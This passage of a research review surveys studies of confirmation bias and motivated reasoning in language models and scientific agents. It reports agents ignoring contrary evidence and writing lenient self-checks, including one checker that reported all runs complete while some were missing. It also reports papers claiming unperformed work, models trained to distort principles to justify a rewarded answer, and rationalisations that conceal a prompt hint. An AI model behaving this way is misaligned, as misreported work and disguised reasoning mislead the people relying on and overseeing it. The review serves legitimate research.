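Jhaveri and colleagues found that Qwen3 models ran fewer negative tests on number rules when reasoning was switched on. But in FalsifyBench, the models that ran the most negative tests were reasoning models.

The choice of models may explain much of this. Jhaveri and colleagues compared the same weights in two modes, whereas each model in FalsifyBench played in only one, and the reasoning models there differ from the others in age, size and maker. Of the reasoning models in the number game, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest and ran the largest share of negative tests with the plain prompt. Both studies are compatible with stronger models testing more widely, whatever effect reasoning itself has.

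The subject matter may also make negative tests easier. A model that suspects "vertebrate" already knows that "animal" is the next category up, and can easily name an animal that is not a vertebrate. Number rules have no such familiar hierarchy. Qwen3-32B ran many more negative tests when Jhaveri and colleagues supplied a list of possible rules, as expected if this explanation is right. The effect of reasoning can change direction even for the same weights, since Qwen3-8B's ratio of negative to positive tests rose slightly with reasoning on in the blicket task.

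Another possible cause is the format of a move. In the number game, the model commits to a guess before it chooses a test. In FalsifyBench, it gives both in one response, which must list the items first, then the hypothesis, then the reasoning. An instruction-tuned model that writes in this order may choose three items and then generate a hypothesis that fits them, so the test would almost always be positive. A reasoning model can settle on a hypothesis in its trace before it writes the response.

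The scoring differs too. In the number game, code scores the tests, so a slip such as treating 91 as prime counts as a negative test. In FalsifyBench, the oracle infers whether the player *expected* the items to fit, so the same slip would count as positive. If models make more slips without reasoning, only the number game will overstate how often they run negative tests in that condition. But in FalsifyBench the model that plays also assigns these labels, and humans checked only the oracle's answers, not the labels.

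Running one model with reasoning on and off in both games, and scoring each test both ways, would distinguish between several of these explanations. FalsifyBench is evidence against the idea that training on reasoning always produces a model that only confirms. It can't show what the training contributed, because the researchers did not train any models.

### When models commit to a rule

A player also has to decide when it has tested enough. *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026) studied this with Eleusis, a card game in which players work out a secret rule about which card may come next. Each turn, the model plays a card from a hand of 12, learns whether the rule allows it, and states its current best hypothesis and its confidence from 0 to 10. It may also make a formal guess. A correct guess earns 31 points minus the number of turns taken, and each wrong guess loses 2 points.

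Suppose a model assigns probability p to its rule being right. Compared with waiting a turn, guessing now gains 1 point if the rule is right and loses 2 if it is wrong, so guessing raises the expected score when p − 2(1 − p) > 0, or p > 2/3. Most models waited until their stated confidence was at least 80%, which was sensible because they were overconfident. When they reported 80%, their rule was often right only about 20% of the time.

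That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because a round ends when the model guesses correctly. For example, a model might reach 80% confidence in ten rounds. In five it has the right rule and guesses at once, and in the other five it has the wrong rule and stays at 80% for four turns. The model would have the right rule in only 5 of the 25 turns, or 20%, even though it was right in half of the rounds.

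Some models had the opposite problem and waited too long to guess. In an updated version on Hugging Face with 15 models, GPT 5.2 Pro eventually solved 97% of rounds but came fifth, because after finding the right rule it waited an average of 4.6 turns before guessing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 guessed too readily.

Louapre did not analyse how the models chose their cards, so the study has no count of positive and negative tests. In one printed game, though, Claude Haiku 4.5's hypothesis was too narrow. The actual rule was that ranks come in pairs, such as two sixes and then two nines, with each pair different from the last. The cards the model had played successfully also happened to alternate between spades and diamonds, and it included this pattern in its hypothesis. A heart or club of a new rank at the start of a pair would have refuted the suit pattern. The only time the model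 tried a club there, it played a third nine, which failed because of its rank but appeared to support the pattern.

### Matching words instead of seeking support

A choice that looks confirmatory can have a simpler cause. In Wason's 1966 selection task, people see four cards and a rule, such as "if one side of a card shows an odd number, the other side shows an uppercase letter." They must pick the cards that could prove the rule false. When the cards show 7, 8, D and d, the correct choice is 7 and d, but people commonly pick 7 and D.

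Wason thought people were seeking support for the rule. Later psychologists proposed matching bias, a tendency to pick the cards that the rule mentions. Adding a negation to the rule distinguishes the two explanations. If the rule is that an odd number *never* has an uppercase letter behind it, D could now refute it, and people still tend to pick 7 and D.

*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on 160 such problems, with and without negation. Half concerned arbitrary pairings like the one above, and half duties, such as a guard who must unlock a door if it is sunny. The table shows how often gpt-oss-20b picked two of the cards in the duty problems.

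| Second half of the rule | Picked the card that fits it | Picked the card that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| "must" | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| "must not" | 7.5% | 92.5% |

gpt-oss-20b tended to pick the card whose words appeared in the rule, which lowered its accuracy in the first row and raised it in the second. In both rows, a model seeking support would have picked the card that fits. Other models that made errors on these problems showed a broadly similar pattern, though gpt-oss-120b made no errors. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, a 2022 paper, found that older models made fewer of these matching errors than people did.

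Matching does not explain the reasoning models' errors on arbitrary rules. Qwen3-32B picked the card that fitted the second half of the rule in 7.5% of problems when the first half was positive, but in 42.5% when it was negated. Some of these answers may be defensible. One rule was that if a card does not show a musical note, the opposite side does not have a word for a feeling. The card reading "Fast" does not show a musical note either, and Abe and colleagues do not state in their printed example prompt that every card has a symbol on one side and a word on the other, so on a literal reading a careful tester should turn that card over too.

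## Scientific agents: does the answer follow the evidence?

In the games described so far, every test returned "yes" or "no". A scientific agent is a language model that runs experiments or analyses in a loop with software tools. Its tests return spectra, error messages and tables of measurements, which it has to interpret to evaluate its hypothesis. It may also be able to give the expected answer without any data. Two studies from 2026 examined whether agents' conclusions depend on the evidence. One labelled the steps in the agents' traces, and the other tested whether editing the data changed the answers.

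### Turning a trace into a graph

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) collected more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains for *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. Some tasks mostly required carrying out a known procedure, such as simulating a molten material. Others required the agent to discover something hidden, such as the metal ions in a solution, the structure of a molecule or the wiring of a resistor network. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each with two simple scaffolds, the programs that pass messages between a model and its tools.

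They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in 626 traces as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements about what the evidence means, or commitments to an answer. In a second pass, the model drew arrows between steps, for example from a hypothesis to its test, from a result to the judgement it informed, or from an old hypothesis to its updated version. A program then searched these graphs for patterns such as ignored evidence, which has no arrow to a later step, and untested claims, which have no arrow to a test.

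In one trace, an agent proposed that an unknown molecule was an isopropyl ester. The simulated spectrum for that ester had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had one from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then attributed the difference to simulation errors and submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer. The graph for this trace has an arrow marking evidence against the hypothesis but no arrow marking an update to it.

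Overall, agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and left a claim untested in 53%. They revised a hypothesis in response to contrary evidence in 26% and tested the same hypothesis in several independent ways in only 7%.

### What the percentages count

A trace counts toward the 68% if it leaves at least one result unused. An agent that receives 20 results and has a 95% chance of using each one would still leave at least one unused in 64% of its traces.

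The labelling rules also inflate this figure. The labelling model had to mark every tool response as evidence, even a message that a file had been saved. This may be why ignored evidence was most common in the procedural domains (82% of traces) and least common where the agent had to discover something (60%). The model also had instructions to leave out an arrow when it was unsure, and it saw only 20 messages at a time, so it could miss that the agent used a result much later. Evidence counts as "ignored" and a claim as "untested" when an arrow is missing, so every arrow the model missed makes the agents look worse.

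Three experts reviewed the model's labels in 25 traces and accepted 95.7% of the labels. But they hardly agreed with one another about which ones were wrong. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, averaged only 0.067 between pairs of experts. Two reviewers who each accepted 96% of the labels at random would agree 92% of the time, and the experts agreed 92.6% of the time. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer an adjusted kappa of 0.853, which in effect assumes that chance agreement is 50%. Neither kappa is much help in judging whether the model failed to draw some arrows.

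The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which the agent was right from the start and had nothing to revise. It is not the share of refutations that led to a revision. Like the count of confirmatory reflections in mathematics, it means little unless we know how often the first idea was wrong. The figures for each model better show what happened after a contradiction.

| Share of traces in which the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
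|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored some evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Left a claim untested | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

A trace can appear in both of the last two rows, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have revised its hypothesis more often than it left a contradiction unresolved. For GPT-4o, the two were about equally common. These figures are uncertain because the text of the paper's appendix gives revision rates of 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, which don't match the appendix's table.

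The models are also old, which limits what the results imply about current agents. But GPT-4o's age is useful for the question of transfer. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, before o1, and it ignored evidence about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out more than a year later. So the behavior probably doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that produced o1 and later reasoning models.

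Ríos-García and colleagues also say that agents fail to adapt their reasoning to the task as a human practitioner would, but they did not label any human traces for comparison. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is a position paper that shares two senior authors with the study. It acknowledges that individual scientists have confirmation bias too, but argues that agents should be compared with science as a whole, where peer review and replication catch some of the errors. This supports holding agents to a high standard, but does not establish whether an agent handles evidence worse than a chemist working alone.

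### Starting from another run's steps

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether a good start would help. They took tasks that an agent solved in 20 to 80% of attempts and started new runs with steps from an earlier one, which had either succeeded or failed. They used either the first one or two steps of the earlier run or all but the last one or two. They executed the tool calls again, so the agent continued from a real state of the experiment.

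Agents given one or two steps from a successful run succeeded more often at building machine-learning models that predict a material's properties. At identifying ions or molecules and planning chemical syntheses, they improved only when given almost the entire run.

This is weaker evidence of poor reasoning than it may seem. A successful attempt to identify a molecule probably starts with requests for the standard spectra, which the agent would have made anyway, and a nearly complete run may already contain the answer. The researchers also measured only success in this experiment. They state in their abstract that the reasoning patterns persist when agents receive nearly complete successful traces, but they do not report labelling the new traces to check.

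The failed runs are more relevant to confirmation bias. When agents identifying ions or molecules received nearly all of a failed run, their success rate dropped to 12% or less. In the machine-learning task, it stayed at 40% or more. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that wrong reasoning anchors the agent, meaning it sticks to the hypothesis it inherits.

Reasoning inherited from a failed attempt to identify ions may make an agent do worse, but the agent also inherits a partly used sample, because each test consumes some of the solution. A better experiment would give one group of agents the failed run's test results and remaining sample, and another group the same plus its reasoning. If the group without the reasoning did better, the inherited reasoning would explain the difference.

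### Scaffolds or training?

Differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in whether runs succeeded, while the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5%. Ríos-García and colleagues infer that better scaffolds alone cannot fix the problem and that training must target reasoning itself.

But a share of variance depends on how much the things being compared differ. The study used three very different models and two similar scaffolds, neither of which asked the agent to keep track of its hypotheses. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, tested a scaffold that keeps a register of hypotheses, each with a probability that the agent can change only by attaching evidence. They gave GPT-5.5 a materials-science problem and ran it three times with this scaffold and three times with an ordinary planning one.

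With the planning scaffold, 83% of the coded steps were tests and none explicitly updated a belief. With the register, an update directly followed 78% of the evidence steps, partly because the register has the agent attach evidence and state its new probability in a single operation. Takahara and Mizoguchi did not compare the accuracy of the conclusions under the two scaffolds, so their result shows that a scaffold can make an agent record its updates, but not that the updates are good.

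In Takahara and Mizoguchi's runs on three such problems, evidence pushed some beliefs across 50%, but every hypothesis that started with a probability above 70% ended up supported. They point out that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough.

The case for changing the training is mostly theoretical so far. Bisht and colleagues argue that journals publish successes and leave out abandoned ideas, so a model trained on the literature cannot learn when to give up a hypothesis. They suggest supplying the missing failures with scientific simulators, which can check a model's predictions as often as training requires. Like the worry about keeping only traces with correct answers, this is an account of how a habit could arise, but nobody in these studies tested either idea by training a model on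 a different selection of texts to see whether the habit changed.

### What one run cannot show

Zhang and Li (2026) argue in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* that reading a single run, however well it is labelled, cannot establish whether the answer came from the data.

Suppose two agents open the same file, run the same analysis, and write the same reasoning and the same correct answer. One would have given a different answer if the data had supported a different one, while the other already knew the answer and would have given it regardless. A judge who sees only this run has no basis for scoring them differently. The only way to find the difference is to give the agents other data. Experiments that slip a hint into a question rely on the same logic.

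The argument applies to the graphs too. An arrow from a result to a conclusion means only that the agent wrote as though the result mattered, and an arrow may be missing because the agent used a result without mentioning it. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) makes a related criticism of large audits of agents. Unless researchers know which explanations the evidence still allows at each point, they cannot tell whether an agent ran the wrong experiment, misread a good one or failed to combine several results.

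By Zhang and Li's argument, a single run can't provide proof, but its trace can still contain useful clues. After each run, their agents reported how well the data supported their answer. When the researchers reversed the evidence, agents reported full support in 84% of the runs where they followed it, but in only 13% of the runs where they kept the original answer.

### Editing the evidence

Zhang and Li took 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. They chose questions that a single statistic could decide, and made three edited versions of each data file:

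- **Evidence kept:** they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the samples, which leaves the supported answer the same.
- **Evidence withdrawn:** they removed what was needed to support the answer, for example by deleting the gene in question.
- **Evidence reversed:** they changed the data to support another option, for example by swapping the values of two genes.

A run on the original data counts towards evidence-grounded accuracy if it passes three conditions:

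a(E) = c, and

a(E_withdrawn) ≠ a(E) or the agent says that the data cannot decide, and

a(E_reversed) = c′.

Here a is the agent's answer, E is the original data, c is the correct option and c′ is the option that the reversed data support. Shuffling changed the answers no more often than rerunning the agent did, so the effects of the other two edits came from changes to the evidence.

One question asks which gene "was used to identify endothelial cells in the human hamstring tendon". Endothelial cells line blood vessels. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the correct answer is PECAM1, which is far more active in endothelial cells than in other cells. For the withdrawn version, the researchers deleted PECAM1 from the file. For the reversed version, they swapped its values with those of PAX7, a marker of muscle stem cells. Six agents completed a total of 16 runs on each version.

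| Runs | Original data | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | Evidence-grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | PECAM1 | PECAM1, but reports that the data cannot decide | PAX7 | Yes |
| 2 (GPT-5.6-Terra) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PAX7 | No |
| 11 (the rest) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | No |

Accuracy on this question is 16 out of 16, but evidence-grounded accuracy is only 3 out of 16. When PECAM1 was missing from the file, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed, chose the gene anyway as "the only option left", and received full marks on the benchmark.

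The three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy across all 18 questions with the data and 83% without any data. Evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Follows reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
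| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The least accurate model was the most grounded, perhaps because it could answer fewer of the questions without the evidence. Some of its lead comes from cases where the evidence was missing and it changed its answer without reporting a problem. Under a stricter measure that requires the agent to report the missing evidence, every agent scores between 17% and 28%. With only 18 questions, the differences between models are uncertain.

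The withdrawal condition is also a harsh test because the agents had to pick an option. A biologist who found PECAM1 missing from the file would still pick it, because the other three genes mark other kinds of cell. When Zhang and Li added an option saying the data were insufficient, the Claude models chose it in 57% of the runs with withdrawn evidence and never with the original data. The question format therefore caused many of the ungrounded answers. But even with the added option, the agents earned 31% of the marks by giving the original answer when the data no longer supported it.

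### Hiding the names of the genes

An agent might fail to follow reversed evidence because it can't analyse the data or because it starts with an answer. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li took ten questions about named genes and replaced every name with a meaningless code, both in the files and in the questions. The evidence was the same, but the agents could no longer recall what each gene does.

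| Claude models, ten questions | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Follows reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded | 39% | 69% |

Accuracy fell almost to chance when the agents had no data but barely changed when they had it, so they could already do the analysis. Once they no longer had an expectation that the reversed evidence contradicted, they followed that evidence in 93% of runs.

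This is good evidence that prior knowledge competes with the data, and it shows how a skilled agent can keep its first guess despite contrary evidence. It is not yet evidence of bias, because hiding the names also removes the agent's only reason to suspect that something is wrong with the file, so a perfectly rational agent would respond the same way.

### When to distrust the data

In another question, Claude Sonnet 5 had to say which cells in the retina express RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive pigment in rod cells. Zhang and Li had swapped the values for rods and cones. The agent found RHO far more active in cones, concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and answered rods. It said its answer came from known biology and not from the data. This run counts as a failure to follow the evidence, but the agent was right that the column was wrong.

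Whether to distrust a surprising result depends on how sure the agent was beforehand and how often such files contain errors. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that the answer is rods, and 1% of files have an error that would produce the reversed pattern. The odds after seeing the data are

(0.999 × 0.01) : (0.001 × 0.99) ≈ 10 : 1

in favour of rods, so the agent should keep its answer and report the conflict. Now suppose that the question is which of two cell types is more common in a tissue, and the agent starts out only 70% sure. With the same error rate, the odds are

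(0.7 × 0.01) : (0.3 × 0.99) ≈ 1 : 42,

so it should change its answer.

Zhang and Li therefore looked separately at the seven questions whose reversals seem biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types. The Claude models followed these reversals in 67% of runs, only slightly more than the 61% for all questions, but the results varied sharply between questions. On five of the seven, the models followed the reversal in 67 to 100% of runs, or 93% on average. They never followed it on the other two, one of which has a second defensible analysis. So the agents mostly did follow reversed evidence when it was believable.

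Most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, which is a stronger sign of bias. An agent that has good reasons to distrust a file should state them. Zhang and Li also object that agents questioned only the data that contradicted the expected answer. To establish this, they would need files with equally obvious faults that support the expected answer. If agents accepted those files without comment, they would be holding evidence against the expected answer to a higher standard. Another test would be to supply a second, independent dataset that agrees with the reversed one. Reasonable distrust should weaken as evidence accumulates, so distrust that didn't weaken would suggest that the agent's conclusion was fixed.

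Relying on prior knowledge did not harm the agents on the original questions, where what they remembered was nearly always right. It would do harm in research meant to find where accepted knowledge is wrong, but none of the questions was of that kind.

### What a judge would reward

If developers make reasoning a training target, as Ríos-García and colleagues recommend, they will need a way to score it, and the obvious choice is to have another language model read the trace. Zhang and Li tested such judges on the runs with reversed evidence. They gave the judges the benchmark's original answer for reference, as is common practice, but did not tell them about the edits to the data.

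They then compared runs that followed the evidence with runs that did not. A judge based on Claude Opus 5.5 scored the run that followed the evidence higher only 12% of the time, counting ties as half, and a judge based on GPT-5.6-Sol did so 10% of the time. Both judges had access to the analysis but mostly rewarded agreement with the reference answer. When the prompt added that matching the reference was not enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support its answer, the figures rose to 83% and 73%.

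In ordinary training, the data and the reference answer would usually agree, so a judge would rarely penalize an agent for following the evidence. But the judge could give the same reward to an agent that remembered the answer and wrote a plausible analysis around it. Developers could use a small set of edited files to check whether a judge does this before using it in training.

### Checks that pass too easily

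Research also involves deciding whether the work is finished. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine agents 15 open problems, most of them from scientists at US national laboratories, and asked for a complete follow-up paper on each. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because of mismatches between the paper and its code, numbers that contradicted the records, or claims about work the agent had not done.

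The researchers read 64 of the traces and found what they call lenient self-verification in 58, meaning that an agent treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite contrary evidence. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. The model then wrote a checker that took its list of experiments from that program, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs were missing.

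This check is empty because it could not have detected an experiment that the agent forgot to schedule. But unlike a model working on a mathematics problem, the agent had an independent standard in its original plan, which was still on file.

The count doesn't show that lenient checking caused the failures. No paper succeeded, so there were no successful traces to compare with, and the researchers did not report how many strict checks the agents made. The integrity results suggest newer models are more careful. GPT-6-Astra passed on 11 of the 15 problems, GPT-5.6-Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while Claude Opus 5, an earlier model in the same series, passed on none.

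## Reasoning towards a conclusion already chosen

The agents that kept their answers after Zhang and Li edited the data may have settled on those answers before they opened the files. Psychologists have long studied a similar habit in people, called motivated reasoning. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals, where people want the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer.

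Kunda argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they can find one. In one experiment, people whose own caffeine habits made an article's conclusion unwelcome were less persuaded by it and named fewer strengths in the research, but they could still tell the stronger parts of the research from the weaker ones.

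### Telling a preference from a poor choice of tests

A reasoner with no preferred answer can still use only positive tests, as many of Wason's students did. Kunda suggested that motives may influence reasoning through this same habit. Someone who wants to be outgoing asks "Am I outgoing?", and a positive test then brings outgoing moments to mind. The question can have this effect even without a motive. In one experiment, people asked whether they were extraverted remembered more extraverted things about themselves than people asked whether they were introverted. Kunda left open whether motives affect anything besides which question people ask.

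A researcher therefore can't tell from one-sided reasoning alone whether a preference caused it. To find out, they have to give the same evidence to people with opposite goals, or opposite evidence to people with the same goal, and see whether their standards differ. This is hard with people because those who want different conclusions usually also start with different beliefs. It is easier with language models because a researcher can train two copies of one model to prefer opposite answers.

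### Reasoning as a tool for argument

Mercier and Sperber (2011) proposed in *Why do humans reason?* that human reasoning evolved mainly to help people produce and evaluate arguments when trying to convince one another. On this view, someone arguing for a claim would be expected to look for support and leave the objections to others.

Mercier and Sperber agree with Klayman and Ha that positive tests are not inherently biased, and compare them to looking for your keys in the pocket where you think you left them. They expect real confirmation bias only when people produce arguments for their own claims, and expect people to look for faults when the claim is someone else's. They cite experiments on the 2-4-6 task in which fewer than one person in ten managed to falsify their own hypothesis, even when told to try, while more people tried to falsify someone else's. On Wason's selection task, about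 10% of people working alone find the right cards, but in one set of experiments groups reached 80%.

In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, the psychologist Jonathan Evans (2011) accepted that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but objected that people now also use it to think ahead and make decisions. He pointed out that people who can't justify their first choice on the selection task sometimes withhold it. Looking for a justification can therefore work as a test, if the search can fail.

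Language models learn from text by people who were often trying to win arguments. If Mercier and Sperber are right that human reasoning evolved for arguing, a model could pick up one-sided justification from ordinary human writing, before it is trained on any reasoning traces. The same writing is full of people attacking each other's claims, so the model should also learn to find faults, and might do it better when a claim appears to be someone else's.

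### Rewarding one kind of conclusion

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a model to have a preference. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct and 299 questions about choosing between a reward now and a larger one later. The model had to write out its reasoning and then recommend an option. They trained one copy by rewarding it for recommending "now" and another by rewarding it for recommending "later". A third copy learned to prefer safe options, a fourth learned to prefer risky ones, and a fifth learned to comply with harmful requests.

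In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every training question. In the four choice tasks, a response scored 1 if it recommended the favoured option and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for breaking the format. The quality of the reasoning did not affect the score. The researchers then trained the model to make the highest-scoring response more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely.

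They then tested each model on about 60 new questions per task, with a list of principles in the prompt that called for the opposite choice. Over the ten rounds, all five models followed these principles less and less, and increasingly distorted them in their reasoning to fit the choice they had learned. In one response, the model recommended the immediate option, although the principles called for the one with the greatest long-term benefit. It misread a principle about helpfulness as supporting its choice and played down another about creating value because "I may not even need it in a year".

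To measure the change, Howe and Carroll had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite score the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The average score rose over training. One of the researchers also scored 50 responses from the eighth round of the task in which a model trained on "now" was told to prefer "later". These scores matched Gemini's exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. With scores grouped as low (1 or 2) or high (3 to 5), Cohen's kappa was 0.80, which is strong agreement.

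This check covers only one task and one late round. It also leaves unclear what the scores measure, because a model can disobey without distorting its reasoning. For example, it could write that the principles favour the later reward but that it recommends the earlier one anyway. The scores rose as obedience fell, so some of the rise may reflect the judge's reaction to disobedience rather than to distorted reasoning. Comparing scores only among responses that disobeyed would help to separate the two.

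The prompt may also have encouraged the behaviour. In the choice tasks, it asked the model which answer seemed right before asking it to work through the principles, much as *STaR* gave its model the answer before asking for reasoning. When the first question was removed, the models obeyed more on average, but in most tasks their obedience still declined over training. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

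Language models that monitor other models by reading their reasoning can also be persuaded by it.

### Learning to justify without a trace to copy

Howe and Carroll's models trained on their own highest-scoring responses, not on one-sided traces supplied for them to imitate. Those responses presumably argued for the rewarded option, but the training prompts contained no opposing principles, so the responses could not have shown the models how to explain a principle away. The models must have learned that elsewhere, perhaps from earlier training on human text.

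Howe and Carroll also cite a 2024 study by Williams and others, who trained models to act unsafely without writing out any reasoning. When asked to explain themselves, the models still produced motivated justifications. One-sided justification is therefore poor evidence that a model copied it from traces. To test this directly, researchers could train one copy of a model to reason before choosing and another to give only its choice, then ask both to reason under opposing principles.

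Reinforcement learning may not always have this effect, though. Howe and Carroll rewarded the same kind of answer every time, which is close to giving the model a directional goal. Reinforcement learning on mathematics is closer to giving it an accuracy goal, since the rewarded answer changes with every problem and consistently preferring one answer would not increase the reward. The result is more relevant to training that regularly rewards one kind of conclusion, such as agreeing with the user.

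### Asking the same question with and without a hint

Howe and Carroll knew what their models preferred because they had trained those preferences into them. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, instead supplied a preferred answer in the prompt. They asked three open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once for each option with a hint favouring that option. Comparing the answers with and without a hint sorts the cases into three main classes, shown here for a hint that favours B.

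| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Motivated |
| A | A | Resistant |
| B | B | Aligned |

In the aligned case, the model would have chosen B anyway, so its agreement with the hint reveals nothing. A fair measure of how easily a hint sways a model leaves these cases out:

P(answer with the hint is B | answer without it is not B).

Models rarely switched to an option that the hint did not favour. This is a useful control because it means the extra text did not simply change the answers at random.

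Some hints attributed the option to an expert, and others put it in a tag labelled as the correct choice. The most effective hints made the option look like the model's own earlier answer and asked the model to explain its reasoning. Of all the hints, these also came closest to asking the model to defend a first guess. Models switched to the hinted option more often on everyday knowledge questions than on algebra problems.

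Switching is not always a fault. Suppose a model thinks A has a 40% chance of being right and B 30%, and it believes that the expert is right 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If the expert picks B, the odds of B against A become

(0.3 × 0.8) : (0.4 × 0.067) ≈ 9 : 1,

so the model should switch. The problem is that it may then write an argument for B that never mentions the expert. Mirtaheri and Belkin removed responses to the expert and tag hints that contained words such as "hint" or "expert", and studied what was left.

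The researchers tested whether a model's switch to the hinted answer could be detected before it wrote any reasoning. They trained a probe, a small statistical model, to predict the switch from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads text. They measured the probe's performance by AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen motivated case a higher score than a randomly chosen case of another class. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and the probe reached 65 to 82%.

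So something in the model's state predicts the switch before the reasoning starts, but it may reflect uncertainty rather than a decision. Models probably follow hints more often when they don't know the answer, and the probe may have detected that. Mirtaheri and Belkin say it is not yet known which features the probe relies on or whether those features cause the switch.

### Changing the answer from inside

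Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide better evidence of cause in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They gave five instruction-tuned models questions with two possible answers and no hints. On most tasks, a probe could predict the final answer from the activations just before the reasoning began, with an AUC above 0.9. On logic problems, where writing out the reasoning helped most, the AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88.

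The researchers then pushed the model's activations towards the opposite answer while it wrote its reasoning. This changed the answer more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. In one case, a model that had answered a sports question correctly switched to the wrong answer and supported it with the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the reasons given were true, but the conclusion did not follow from them.

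Even when a model has an answer before it writes out its reasoning, the written reasoning can still change that answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, models usually gave the same answer as before. But when they replaced it with misleading reasoning on questions about anachronisms, all five models changed more than half of their answers.

The pushes rarely changed the answer in a model trained for long reasoning. Such training may make models commit to an answer later, but the unrelated pushes also had little effect, so this model may have been harder to disturb in general.

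### How strongly a model leans

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured a model's initial leaning from the probability it gave to each option when it answered without reasoning. For n options with probabilities pᵢ, they calculated

H = −(1 / log n) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

H is 0 when the model assigns all the probability to one option and 1 when it assigns every option equal probability, so a low value means the model leans strongly towards one option.

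One study examined whether a model's initial leaning affects the reasoning it writes and how it uses that reasoning to choose an answer. When Mistral-7B strongly favoured one answer to a CommonsenseQA question from the start, its reasoning was shorter, gave fewer grounds for rejecting the other options, and more often supported its original choice. Confirmation bias would produce this pattern, but so would easy questions, because they need less discussion and the first answer is usually right.

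To study separately how models use reasoning, Wan and colleagues gave each of two models reasoning written by the other. They chose cases where this reasoning supported a different answer from the receiving model's own. The table shows how often the receiving model adopted the answer that the reasoning supported.

| Reader and questions | Strong leaning | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, everyday knowledge | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
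| OLMo2-7B, everyday knowledge | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
| Mistral-7B, social situations | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |
| OLMo2-7B, social situations | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |

The leaning clearly affects how a model uses reasoning it did not write, but the table does not show whether that influence is too strong. It counts how often the reader followed the borrowed reasoning, not how often following it led to the right answer. Some of that reasoning was probably wrong, and a reader with good grounds for confidence should be harder to persuade.

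Writing out reasoning slightly lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, from 71.1% to 69.0%, but raised it from 21.7% to 34.3% on algebra problems. Wan and colleagues attribute the contrast to confirmation bias, which they expect to matter more when a question depends on subjective or recalled knowledge. A simpler explanation is that algebra requires intermediate calculations, which the model can't do well without writing them down. Either way, results on everyday questions may be weak evidence of how models check their work in mathematics.

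The hint and leaning experiments didn't vary a model's training, so they can't show where the habit came from, but their methods could be used to test whether it transfers from training traces. If fine-tuning on one-sided traces makes a model more confirmatory, that model should follow opposing reasoning less often than an equally confident model fine-tuned on balanced traces. The comparison would also have to include accuracy, because a model that has learned to reject bad arguments would follow fewer of them too.

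## Training on traces that contain mistakes and recoveries

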